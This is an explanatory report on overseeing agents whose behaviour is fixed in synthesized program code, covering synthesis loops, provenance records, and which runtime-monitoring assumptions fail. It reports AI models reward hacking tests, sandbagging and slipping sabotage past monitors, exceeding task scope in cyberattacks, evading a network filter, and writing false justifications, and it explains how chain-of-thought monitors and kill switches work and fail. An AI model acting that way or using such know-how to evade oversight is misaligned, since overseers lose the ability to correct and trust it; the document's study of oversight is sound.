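# Overseeing agents whose behaviour is fixed in program code: review before release, records of how the code was made, and monitoring in service

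## What a code-based policy is and how it is made

An AI agent is a software system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and observes again, usually many times and in pursuit of a goal. The surroundings may be a game board, a robot's workbench or a folder of invoices. An agent's policy is its method for turning what it observes into an action. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. It is unrelated to an organisation's written policies, which are called "rules" here. In notation, a policy is a function π that maps an observation o to an action a = π(o). Many policies also take earlier observations as input.

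Most agents built on large language models are model-run agents, in which the model itself serves as π. Surrounding software sends the model the latest observation, the model returns an action, the software carries it out, and the cycle repeats. With a code-based policy, a language model writes an ordinary program, someone tests and releases it, and from then on the program chooses every action without the model.

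The synthesizer is the model, or the coding agent built around a model, that writes the program. It rarely gets the program right the first time, so it works in a synthesis loop, in which it writes a version, gets feedback from a test run, and uses that feedback to rewrite the program. The artifact is the finished program that goes into service, together with its dependencies, settings and data files. The specification is the written statement of what the program must and must not do. It often contains little detail. For one of the game-playing programs described below, it consisted of a description of the game and its permitted actions, two function signatures, a line about maximising the final reward, and some advice on coding style.

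An overseer can examine such a program before release, which is called static review. They can also read its provenance record, which describes the model, instructions, tests, feedback and people that produced it. Once the program is running, they can watch what it does and block it where necessary, which is called runtime monitoring.

### Where the model sits

Engineers combine language models and programs in four main ways, and the differences that matter for oversight are when the model runs and what its output determines.

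A pure program does not call a model in service. The model's work ends before the agent takes its first action, so the operator could delete the synthesizer without changing the agent's behaviour.

A program with bounded model calls controls the order of steps but, at certain points, calls a model to do one narrow task, with the trigger and output format fixed in advance. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fetching eight web pages, summarising each and writing a report. If a model runs this task, it may at any turn fetch the first page twice, miss the fifth or stop early. If a three-line loop runs it, all eight pages are processed and the model only writes summaries. The paper's design also allows the model to use any tool inside a call, and the model's answer may determine which stage the program enters next. Such a call is hardly bounded, and it brings the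 design closer to a model-run agent.

Many robot systems use a third arrangement, in which a model writes a new program at each step. In *MoCaP* (2026), a system for mobile robots, the model at step t receives the instruction q, some startup guidance a₀, the current observation õₜ and the conversation so far hₜ. It returns a program cₜ = π(q, a₀, õₜ, hₜ), which the robot executes before the model receives the next observation. Here π is the model, and the program is only its latest action. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a set of 25 manipulation tasks, tests agents that work in the same way. This arrangement is attractive for its robustness. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that several rounds of code writing with feedback from execution, along with some other additions, made robot control substantially more reliable.

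The fourth arrangement is the model-run agent, whose actions can vary a good deal in size. In the robot system of *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), one action is a call to a ready-made tool that carries out a whole motion from approach to retreat, and the model chooses its next action only when the tool has finished.

Whether the program will stay the same over time is a better guide to the type of arrangement than its name. Robotics researchers use "code as policy" for the third arrangement, but *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) uses it differently. In that paper, a model develops a program over ten training episodes, a validation procedure selects one version, and that version runs unchanged on all the test episodes. It belongs to the second arrangement because the program may also consult a vision-language model about what the camera shows.

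The first two arrangements are the main subject here, because only they produce a finished artifact that someone can examine at leisure before it acts. Strictly, only the first, the pure program, is a code-based policy. The second is a program of the same kind with exceptions written into it.

Code-based policies predate the current systems. Programmatic reinforcement learning, which dates from 2018, represented policies as programs, often in small purpose-built languages. *Code as Policies* (2022), from Google's robotics group, showed that a language model given a few example commands with matching code could write Python for new commands, including feedback loops that read the output of object detectors. In 2023 Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft, built up a library of skills stored as code. Both systems still had a language model available to write the next program.

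### One synthesis loop, step by step

Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoHarness* that 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash in a chess competition between language models came from illegal moves. The team, at Google DeepMind, therefore had the same model write code to prevent such moves. They tested this on 145 one- and two-player games from TextArena, a collection of text-based games, and left out nine whose moves are free conversation. Where a game's observation listed the available moves, they deleted the list so that the code had to work out which moves were legal.

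The synthesizer fills in two Python functions: `propose_action`, which takes the board as text and returns a move, and `is_legal_action`, which takes a board and a move and returns true or false. Each version of this pair is a node in a tree, and its revisions are its children.

Each round starts by using Thompson sampling to choose a node to revise. The method keeps an uncertain estimate of how promising each node is, based on the share of its program's moves that the game accepted. It then draws a random value from each estimate and chooses the node with the highest value. This usually selects programs with a high share of accepted moves, but occasionally selects one that has rarely been revised.

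The program then plays ten copies of the game in parallel for up to 1,000 steps, stopping at the first illegal move or crash. Up to five failed steps go to a component called the critic, which combines the error messages. The model receives the failing boards, the errors and the old code, and writes a new version. If `is_legal_action` approved a move that the game rejected, the model rewrites both functions. If `is_legal_action` correctly flagged the move as illegal but `propose_action` offered it anyway, the model rewrites only `propose_action`. The loop ends when every move is legal or time runs out. It took 14.5 rounds on average, and 64 for chess.

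In this first version, the model still chooses the moves and the code checks them, so the agent is model-run with a filter. If the code rejects a move, the model tries again with a warning in its prompt. Over 16 one-player games, the filter raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro. The claim that the filter prevents all illegal moves held in the test runs, but in actual play the filtered agent made some illegal moves in seven of the 16 games, with a low of 96.59% legal moves in a sliding-tile puzzle. The difference is probably because the test runs contained mostly moves that the code itself had proposed, while a language model proposes more unusual ones.

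The team then stopped using the model during play and let `propose_action` choose the moves. For this they changed the score that guides the search. A program that makes an illegal move gets H = 0. Any other gets H = 0.5 + 0.5r, where r is the reward, from 0 to 1, given only at the end of the game. A program that plays legally but earns no reward therefore scores 0.5, and anything higher reflects how well it plays. The search took 89.4 rounds on average, with a limit of 256, and reached a mean score of 0.939.

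Over the same 16 games, the programs averaged 0.870 and GPT-5.2-High, the strongest model in the comparison, averaged 0.844. The programs did better in only three games, while the model did better in five and the other eight were ties. The programs' higher average comes from large wins in a peg-jumping puzzle (1.000 to 0.429) and the sliding-tile puzzle (0.597 to 0.183), which outweighed a heavy loss in Bandit (0.459 to 1.000). To save money, the team also ran GPT-5.2-High only five times per game, compared with twenty for the programs. It is fair to conclude that the programs played about as well as the model, but the evidence that they played better is weak. The difference in running cost is much clearer. Playing with the programs cost next to nothing, excluding the model calls used to write them, while the runs of GPT-5.2 in its two settings cost about $640.

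Lou and colleagues did not attempt two-player games in this form. Playing well against an opponent often requires searching through possible moves and replies during the game. To do this, the program would need its own simulation of the game, which they judged hard to synthesize for text games.

The Minesweeper program is an example of the result. It opens near the centre, applies rules of deduction until no more cells are provably safe or mined, then estimates the risk of each remaining cell and picks the one with the lowest risk. A patient reader can follow all of the code and would notice that it breaks ties at random, so the same board can lead to different moves unless the operator fixes the random seed. The risk estimate assumes ten mines, which a comment in the code justifies as a common setup.

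*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler synthesis loop for Atari games, with no tree. The model always revises the latest program based on how it played, and the system stores the best one so far. In Pong, an early version steered the paddle to the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The revision aimed at where the ball would be five ticks later and cut the tolerance from 8 pixels to 4, and the score rose from −8 to +18. But 72% of the 360 episodes scored below the best program already found in that run, so a system that released its latest version instead of its best would usually release a worse one.

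### Programs written from the environment's source code

The synthesizer in those experiments had to infer how the game worked from descriptions and play. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead gave a coding agent the source code of each environment, including the parts that compute the next state and the reward. They call such code a readable world model. The agent was OpenAI's Codex, running on the model GPT-6 Astra.

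Codex read the code, wrote a policy, ran it, studied the failures and revised it, with no human involved. For the online tasks, where it could try out its programs, it had a budget of 1,600 episodes, including failed ones, and the version with the best score over a full 100-episode validation became the final policy. The team then evaluated that policy separately on fresh random seeds and never showed Codex the results. During this evaluation, the program received the same observations as its learned competitors, and no model ran. The team repeated everything three times.

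The 16 online tasks covered StarCraft combat, coordination among several agents, navigation on a grid and simple simulated physics. The programs beat model-free reinforcement learning, which learns from reward without building a model of its environment, on 15 of them. The exception was a StarCraft battle of eight units against nine, which the programs won 85.33% of the time and the learned policy 94.79%. On DoorKey, where the agent must find a key and open a door, Codex needed 1,789 steps of experience to reach the target of 80% success. DreamerV3, a model-based learner, needed 400,000, and the model-free method never reached the target. The saving was smaller on a two-legged walking task, at 529,773 steps against 633,333.

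The study's control experiment suggests that access to the source code does not fully explain these results. Without access, Codex scored lower on average in eight online tasks, higher in three and the same in five, and its programs still beat the model-free learner in the same 15. Access made a much larger difference when Codex had only a fixed set of recordings to work from. On one simulated kitchen task with few successful examples, it raised the score from 40.92 to 96.17.

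Withholding the source may make little difference when a benchmark is public, because the model may remember it from training. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, ran a similar loop with Gemini 3 Pro and found that it reproduced a maze layout from public documentation. They replaced that maze with a layout of their own. They also tested five randomly generated grid worlds, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. The programs again matched the best reinforcement learner, though both failed on the same two grid worlds. Memory of the benchmarks therefore cannot explain all of the programs' results.

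In both studies, programs fell behind learned methods on locomotion. Zhang and colleagues report that on recorded data for simulated locomotion their programs averaged 59.9, while the best learned method averaged 80.6. On tasks for a dexterous robot hand, the averages were 17.4 and 34.8. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's programs matched or beat reinforcement learning in 15 of 19 environments but fell behind on locomotion, where each action is a set of joint torques. They did not fall behind on robot-arm tasks where each action moves the gripper. Language models seem to write good rules for movements that people can describe in words.

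One remedy is to have the model write the policy's structure and a separate optimiser find the numbers. For continuous control, Ahmed and colleagues have the model write a list of features φ(o, t), such as body posture or a periodic signal. The optimiser then fits a matrix W, and the action is W φ(o, t), clipped to the permitted range. Their simulated cheetah covered 212 metres in 1,000 steps. They did not compare these controllers with reinforcement learning trained online on the same tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gap with reinforcement learning this method closes.

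It also changes what there is to read, because the matrix is part of the artifact. A table of fitted weights is harder to interpret than a Minesweeper rule, so a reader may not be able to understand a policy even though it is code. Zhang and colleagues have a similar case, in which Codex used ten recorded runs to build a cheetah controller that is a statistical regression model.

### Why people choose code, and where it does not suit

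The most common reason for having a model write a program instead of doing the task itself is cost. *Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) gives an example in which a user has a table of 10,000 reports of aircraft striking wildlife and wants to know which five species caused the most damage. The model receives only a 4-kilobyte description of the table's columns. It returns a few lines of JavaScript, which run on the user's machine and rank Canada geese first, at $15.4 million. The user can keep the program and run it on next year's file without calling a model. The data also stays with its owner, which may matter more than cost for bank statements or health records. Compiled AI, a system that generates business workflows on the same principle, broke even with a model-run agent after roughly seventeen transactions.

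Speed matters when the environment keeps changing while the agent chooses an action. Ahmed and colleagues measured 11.4 microseconds per action for their Atari programs and 1.29 seconds for an agent that called a model for every action, about 100,000 times as long.

Repeatability is the reason most relevant to oversight. Qi and colleagues argue that because a model samples each decision about what to do next, errors compound as a run gets longer. If each decision has a 0.99 probability of being right, independently of the others, a run of fifty has about a 61% chance of containing no mistakes, and a better model only delays the decline. This calculation is too pessimistic for agents that notice their mistakes and go back, as many do. Still, when Qi and colleagues used their program to control the loop, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 86.8% of a set of computer-use tasks within 15 steps. The same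 model scores 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps, although this was not a matched trial.

A code-based policy requires a task whose structure a person or a model can write down beforehand. Summarising free text or judging the tone of a letter needs a model at run time. Qi and colleagues concede that open-ended research may go better when a model directs it. The Atari programs cannot work from pixels, so they depend on separate software that turns each image into a list of objects.

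Code can also fail when conditions differ from those it was written for. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the agent's field of view on DoorKey from 7×7 cells to 5×5, the success rate of the finished programs fell from 100% to zero. One rewrite by Codex restored it, with no further practice. Their program for eight StarCraft units against nine could not run with other numbers of units. After a rewrite, it won 94% of battles with ten units against eleven, but none with twenty-seven against thirty.

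A crash or a collapse in the score is at least easy to notice. The bird-strike program declares which two columns it depends on, so if someone renames one of them, the check fails before the program gives a wrong answer. But if next year's file lists costs in thousands of dollars under the old column name, the check still passes, and the program prints totals a thousand times too small.

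## Which assumptions of runtime monitoring fail when code decides

Many of the methods people use to monitor agents today need a model to be running when the agent acts. If a model-run agent had added up the bird-strike costs, it might have remarked in its written reasoning that the totals looked small, and someone reading along could have stopped it. The program outputs only the wrong total, with no reasoning for anyone to read.

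*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing a system before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Replacing the model with a program changes monitoring the most. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A program can be highly monitorable by this definition. But engineers designed current monitors for agents with a model inside, and these monitors rely on six things that a program may lack: written reasoning, internal activations, the ability to refuse or ask, a provider that sees each request, central correction, and a pace that people can follow.

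### Written reasoning before the action

Reasoning models work through a task in a text called a chain of thought before they act or answer. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads this text, usually along with the agent's actions, and flags anything suspicious. The operator can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate it. The monitor is typically another language model, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

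A model's written reasoning may contain evidence that its final answer lacks. According to the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), this is because developers using reinforcement learning mostly reward a model for its final answer and do not grade its reasoning, so training puts little direct pressure on the reasoning to look harmless. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their tests.

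Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect such evidence. The first is necessity. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, computes each token (a word or part of a word) by passing information up through a fixed number of layers. A late layer's result can reach an earlier layer only through the tokens the model writes, so a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the text. The second is propensity, since models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This reason is weaker because training or a warning that someone is reading may change the habit. Korbak and colleagues accept that even on a hard task, a model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning.

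This kind of monitoring has become less dependable since then. In March 2026, the title of OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* was still a fair summary of the evidence. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in OpenAI's tests, with chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions to change how it reasoned 60.9% of the time. Its predecessor did so 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning.

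When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI says most of this evidence comes from such adversarial tests. It also says that it has not seen messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions.

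Chain-of-thought monitoring will probably keep getting harder. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models which predict text better can also reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they do write. They call these imperfect proxies for monitorability but expect monitoring to get harder. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times and so do more computation between tokens. The safety experts it cites worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from AISI's own testing that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening,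 some faster than they expected. Developers may be able to reverse part of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output, and monitorability improved in all three degraded models they tried.

A pure program produces no chain of thought. The nearest equivalent is a trace, a log of which branches of the code ran and with what values. When the Minesweeper program from Lou and colleagues' experiments opens a cell, a trace could record that the program found no provably safe cell and that the one it opened had the lowest estimated risk. A trace is more trustworthy than a chain of thought on the points it covers, because the values in it are the ones that determined the action.

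But a trace contains nothing about purpose. If a program pays a fraudulent invoice because of a bad rule, the trace is the same whether the synthesizer wrote the rule by mistake or planted it on purpose. Comments in the code may give reasons, as with the comment about ten mines, but they do not run, so no test will expose a false one. Evidence of purpose has to come from reading the code and the record of how it was made.

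### Activations inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute while producing each token. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as deception, from those numbers. The simplest probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations at one layer, the weights w and the constant b are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. If p exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

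Probes are attractive because they may detect something the model has computed but not written down. For that reason, OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative to reading Astra's reasoning, Financial Express reports. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues thought that turning research on model internals into reliable tools for overseeing agents would still need breakthroughs. Bakker and Anwar found that their extra training also helped probes predict unsafe responses, which suggests that the two methods can be compatible.

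A pure program has no activations to monitor, but little is lost because an engineer can print its variables. If a Minesweeper program computes a cell's estimated risk under that name, nobody needs to train a classifier to infer it. Fitted numbers are harder to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues' cheetah controller computes its action as W φ(o, t), and the entries of W have no names. Each entry is exactly the change in one joint's torque for a unit change in one feature, as long as the action stays inside the permitted range, but a reader cannot easily tell from the matrix how the cheetah will move.

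If the artifact makes bounded model calls, the model it calls has activations, but only whoever hosts the model can read them. These activations concern a narrow task, such as finding the date on an invoice. A probe might help to judge how the model read the invoice, but it could reveal little about what the program does with the date.

### A model that can refuse or ask

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model-run agent may refuse at any step, including halfway through a task when the task's purpose becomes clear. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make the model's refusals more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. An agent can also stop and ask a person when its instructions are ambiguous. Refusing and asking are not strictly monitoring, but many operators count on them when deciding how closely to watch an agent.

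Overseers should not rely too much on a model to stay within its assigned scope. AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks with a limited scope, and it completed an attack on third parties in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Financial Express, the model often recognised the limits in its reasoning and went past them anyway. It exceeded them much less often when the testers stated that anything not listed was out of scope.

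A program refuses a request or asks a question only where someone has written a branch for it. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example program that decides whether an insurer will cover a GLP-1 drug, a type of medicine for diabetes and weight loss. A bounded model call extracts four facts from the patient's chart: whether they have a type 2 diabetes diagnosis, their A1C (a measure of blood sugar), their body mass index (BMI), and whether the required first treatments have failed. The code then approves anyone with the diagnosis, as well as anyone with a BMI of at least 30 whose earlier treatment failed, and denies everyone else.

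The program refers a case to a person only when the A1C value is outside the range from 3 to 20. But the coverage rule doesn't use A1C. It uses BMI, and the printed program omits a check, required by the specification beside it, that BMI lies between 10 and 100. If the model misread a BMI of 28 as 280 for a patient whose earlier treatment had failed, the program would approve the drug, whereas a clerk would have gone back to the chart. The listing may be abridged, and the working system may include the check. The omission is also easy to find, because a reviewer can compare the program's conditions for referring a case with the specification line by line, which nobody can do with a model's tendency to refer cases.

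The synthesizer can refuse to write the program, but it has only a general description to judge by, and a harmless description can cover a harmful case. For example, it might be asked for a program that pays any invoice matching a purchase order, without seeing any of the invoices.

A pure program's inability to reconsider has one advantage, which is that nobody can override its rules by planting text in its input. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a document in the hope that a model will follow them. A pure program processes those instructions only as a string of characters. Bounded model calls bring back some of the risk. The program can check that a model's answer has the right format, but Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that this does not catch a well-formed but false answer.

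### A provider that sees each request

When a company hosts the model that runs an agent, every decision the agent makes passes through the company's servers. The company can run classifiers on each request, link it to an account and decline to answer the next one. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use in external deployment for misalignment. Inside OpenAI, monitoring alerts people who can stop the work, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026).

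OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced in November 2026 for the company's research infrastructure, is an example of a cut-off. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each research job gets an identifier when it starts and sends it with every request for model output. The server that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Within 35 seconds of a person or a monitoring system terminating the job, the server begins denying all its further requests. If Control Room itself fails, the servers deny every request. OpenAI put the check at the model because research teams' code varies and changes too often to be a good place for critical safeguards.

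CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a terminated job may keep running but gets no more output from the model. Cutting off that output stops a model-run agent from making new decisions, but it has no effect on a pure program, which would keep paying invoices even if the model provider closed the operator's account or went out of business.

If the synthesizer is a hosted model, its provider sees the synthesis loop. The provider can examine the requests for code and knows which account they came from. It cannot tell whether anyone released the program, how many copies are running or what they are doing. If a copy causes harm, the provider has no request to match with the action, so tracing the action back depends on the operator's logs and the provenance record.

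When a program calls a model for bounded steps, the model's provider sees only fragments of what the program does. A request to extract the total from an invoice looks the same whether the program then pays the invoice or forges a second one. If the provider cuts off access, only the step that needs the model stops, and what the program does next depends on how it handles errors. The insurance program tries the call up to three times, and the listing does not show what it does after that.

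Operators who run open-weight models on their own machines have no provider monitoring to lose when code makes the decisions. Other operators have to replace that monitoring with their own checks at the point where actions leave the program, for example with a reference monitor, a separate component that can refuse an action.

### Central correction

A provider can correct a fault in a hosted model once, and every agent that calls the model then gets the corrected version. OpenAI, for example, continues to monitor several categories of harmful request after launch and adjusts its safeguards. An operator can do something similar by editing the standing instructions sent with each request.

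Correcting a program's source code or improving the synthesizer does not change the copies already running. The assumption of ten mines will remain in existing copies of the Minesweeper program however good later versions of Gemini become. The operator has to produce and test a new version, then find and replace every old copy. Software companies have done this for decades, so central correction remains possible, but it requires a list of which version runs where, and that list is unlikely to include a copy of the bird-strike script that someone saved on a laptop.

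Operators also can't change the rules in plain language when the agent's behaviour is fixed in code. If they tell a model-run agent to stop paying a certain supplier, it will probably stop from the next request. Making the same change to a coded agent requires new code, or a setting that its developers already included.

In compensation, nobody can change the program by accident. When a provider updates a model, agents that worked well may start to behave differently even though their operators have changed nothing. Trooskens and colleagues warn that generated code may need to be validated again after a model update. For a pure program, this should apply only to versions written after the update.

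### A pace that people can follow

Trooskens and colleagues compared generated programs with direct calls to Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark of 400 requests that required picking the right function and filling in its arguments. The programs took a median of 4.5 milliseconds, compared with 2,004 for the model. Their times also varied less, by about 10 milliseconds compared with more than 1,100 for the model.

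A model-run agent that takes two seconds per decision can make 30 decisions a minute, but a person who needs ten seconds to approve each one can handle only six. Approving every action is therefore already unrealistic for a busy model-run agent, and operators who require approval reserve it for a few important steps. At 4.5 milliseconds per decision, the program can make about 13,000 decisions a minute. A second model that checked each action beforehand would take hundreds of times as long as the program took to choose it.

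Delays in stopping an agent also matter more when a program makes the decisions. In the 35 seconds that Control Room may need, a model-run agent at this pace makes 17 decisions and a program about 7,800. People can take much longer. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* recounts an incident in September 2026 in which an agent in training at OpenAI got around a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours because of confusion about whether to stop it. In that time, an agent at the model's pace would make about 4,500 decisions and the program about two million.

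These figures are upper limits. An invoice program makes only as many decisions as there are invoices, and its operator can make it wait for a person's approval on invoices above a certain amount. In a video game or a financial market, a program that waits may act too late to be useful. People can approve such a program before release, or approve a class of actions, but they cannot approve each action.

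Bounded model calls slow the program down again. On 5,680 scanned invoices, Trooskens and colleagues' version with such calls took a median of 2,695 milliseconds and a mean of over ten seconds, because about a tenth of the cases needed retries. A version without any model took 0.6 milliseconds but got only 20.3% of the key fields right, while the version with model calls got 80.0% right. Many business programs will therefore include such calls, so they will keep some of the slowness of a model-run agent, and the model provider will still be able to see some of what they do.

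### What still works

Controls that deal only with actions still work when code, rather than a model, chooses the action. A log can record each payment, message or movement. Permissions determine which files and accounts an agent can reach, so a bank that has given an agent read-only access will reject a transfer whether a program or a model requests it. Limits on spending and on the number of actions per minute also still apply, and they matter more because code acts faster. An operator can also stop the process or switch off the machine it runs on, if they know which machine that is.

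The logs of a pure program contain less than those of an agent that reasons as it runs. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that organisations should base their testing and debugging of agents on the trajectory, the full record of a run, since trajectories are "available for any agent". Each step of a trajectory has four parts: the agent's internal reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it actually took, and what it then observed. A pure program can supply all of these except the reasoning. Methods that search the reasoning for the origin of a mistake therefore can't be used, but a trace of the code can often locate the origin more precisely.

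### Replaying a decision

After an incident, investigators can run a program again on the same input and get the same decision. They can stop it at any line, change one value to see whether the outcome changes, and check that a corrected version handles the case properly. With a model-run agent, they can read the record of what happened but may not be able to reproduce it. Huo and colleagues point out that when a test of such an agent fails, developers may not know whether the cause is a defect or random sampling.

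Trooskens and colleagues compare generated programs with direct model calls using entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of runs on identical input that produce output i. H is zero when all runs agree. The generated programs had zero entropy, with 100% of outputs reproducible, compared with 95% for direct model calls, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. If each decision repeats with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a run of twenty decisions has only a 36% chance of repeating in full.

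Few useful programs are repeatable without some effort. In notation, a repeatable program computes

(aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = f(oₜ, sₜ),

where oₜ is the observation at step t, sₜ is everything the program remembers, and aₜ is the action. The function f must stay the same, and nothing else may influence the result. This gives four conditions.

The code's dependencies must not change, including library versions, settings and data files. A new release of a numerical library may round differently and reverse the result of a close comparison.

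The program must have no hidden state. If it reads a file it wrote yesterday, or a database that another program can change, sₜ must include those contents. Some hidden state is hard to notice. For example, many of these programs are written in Python, which can loop through a set of words in a different order each time the program starts.

The program must not use a clock or a random source. The Minesweeper program breaks ties at random, and a rule that pays invoices due within seven days depends on the current date.

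It must not make bounded model calls, because the model may answer differently the second time.

A program that breaks one of the last two conditions can still be replayed if the operator records the values it received. The function becomes f(oₜ, sₜ, xₜ), where xₜ contains the random numbers, the time and the model's outputs. Investigators can feed the recorded xₜ back in to reproduce the program's decision without querying the model again, but this does not explain why the model produced that output.

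The log must also contain the inputs needed to replay a decision. The insurance program records its decision and a version number but not the patient's data, so anyone replaying a denial would have to get the extracted values, or the chart and the model's answer, from somewhere else. The replay should also run with the program's outputs disconnected, because a program that pays invoices may otherwise pay the same one again.

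A program also repeats its mistakes. A model might misjudge a certain kind of invoice one time in twenty, but a program with the same fault in a rule misjudges it every time, in every copy. This makes the fault easier to find, but it does more damage until someone finds it.

### Where the reasoning went

The reasoning about how to play Minesweeper took place in the synthesis loop, which in Lou and colleagues' experiment ran for about 1,400 rounds in total to produce 16 short programs. Any explanation of why the Minesweeper program assumes ten mines, beyond the brief comment, would be in that loop.

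The synthesizer is a model, often running as a full agent, so the assumptions that fail once the program is in service still hold while the program is being written. An overseer can read the model's reasoning, the host can probe its activations, the model can refuse, and the provider of a hosted model can cut it off. There is also no rush, because the program has not yet acted. However, the overseer learns only about how the program was written, not about any particular decision it later makes.

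This material is easy to lose. In Compiled AI's published procedure, a model writes code from a specification and receives the errors from failed checks, but the procedure returns only the finished artifact. The company may well store the prompts and errors, but the procedure does not require it, and the program runs equally well without them. Even a complete archive needs sorting. In a tree search like Lou and colleagues', most of the reasoning concerns versions that were not chosen. Only the path from the first version to the chosen one bears directly on the released program, and a provenance record can preserve that path.

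### Whether much is lost

There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning was never a reliable guide to its decisions, and a sceptic could argue that a program without any is therefore hardly worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. After the researchers rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications.

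Exame also reports an AISI result in which a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, read records of simulated tasks where GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Perhaps the reasoning gave it a plausible excuse for each violation, but nobody has established the cause. OpenAI did not state how many records the comparison included.

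The hint experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. Korbak and colleagues object that such tests use simple questions, which a model can answer without writing anything down, so they do not measure how much it reveals when it has to reason at length. Exame cites later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. A monitor also does not need a complete account of the model's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring reasoning on whether a reader can follow it and whether it covers what the reader needs. Exame also describes tests in which reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

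So the sceptic is right that losing the chain of thought at run time may matter little in some settings, and it will probably matter less as models get better at controlling what they write. But the argument covers only one of the six assumptions. When code decides, oversight also loses the provider's cut-off and an agent that would stop to ask about a BMI of 280.

Whether code or a chain of thought is more useful also depends on what the overseer wants to know. Readable code is the better source for predicting what the agent will do, because the code, with its dependencies and data, is the computation, while a chain of thought is a partial and sometimes misleading account of one. But the code may not show why a rule is there or whether anyone intended its effects, and the synthesizer's reasoning may be the only written evidence of either. That reasoning can be partial or misleading too,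 although writing a good program is often hard enough that the synthesizer probably has to do much of its thinking in text.

The table applies to a pure program, one that makes no model calls. Adding bounded model calls partly restores the first five assumptions for the steps that use them, but it also slows those steps down and makes decisions harder to repeat.

| Assumption | Fails, weakens or holds | Replacement |
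|---|---|---|
| There is written reasoning to read before the action | Fails | Trace of branches and values; the code itself; the synthesizer's reasoning, if someone kept it |
| There are internal activations to probe | Fails | Direct inspection of variables |
| The agent may refuse or ask | Fails, except where someone coded it | Written conditions for stopping or asking a person, checked against the specification |
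| The provider can classify, attribute or cut off each request | Fails in service; holds during synthesis with a hosted model | Operator's own logs and a control point for outgoing actions |
| One central change corrects every copy | Weakens | List of running versions; tested replacement of each copy |
| A person has time to approve decisions | Fails where the task cannot wait; weakens elsewhere | Approval of the program or of classes of action; coded pauses for large or unusual cases |
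| The operator can log actions | Holds, without the reasoning | Log that also records inputs and program version |
| Permissions, spending limits and rate limits apply | Holds | None needed, but limits must suit the program's speed |
| Stopping the host stops the agent | Holds | None needed, but the operator must know every host |
| Investigators can repeat a decision | Holds better than for a model, if the four conditions are met | Recorded random numbers and times where the program uses them |

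## How the objective, the feedback and the selection shape the program

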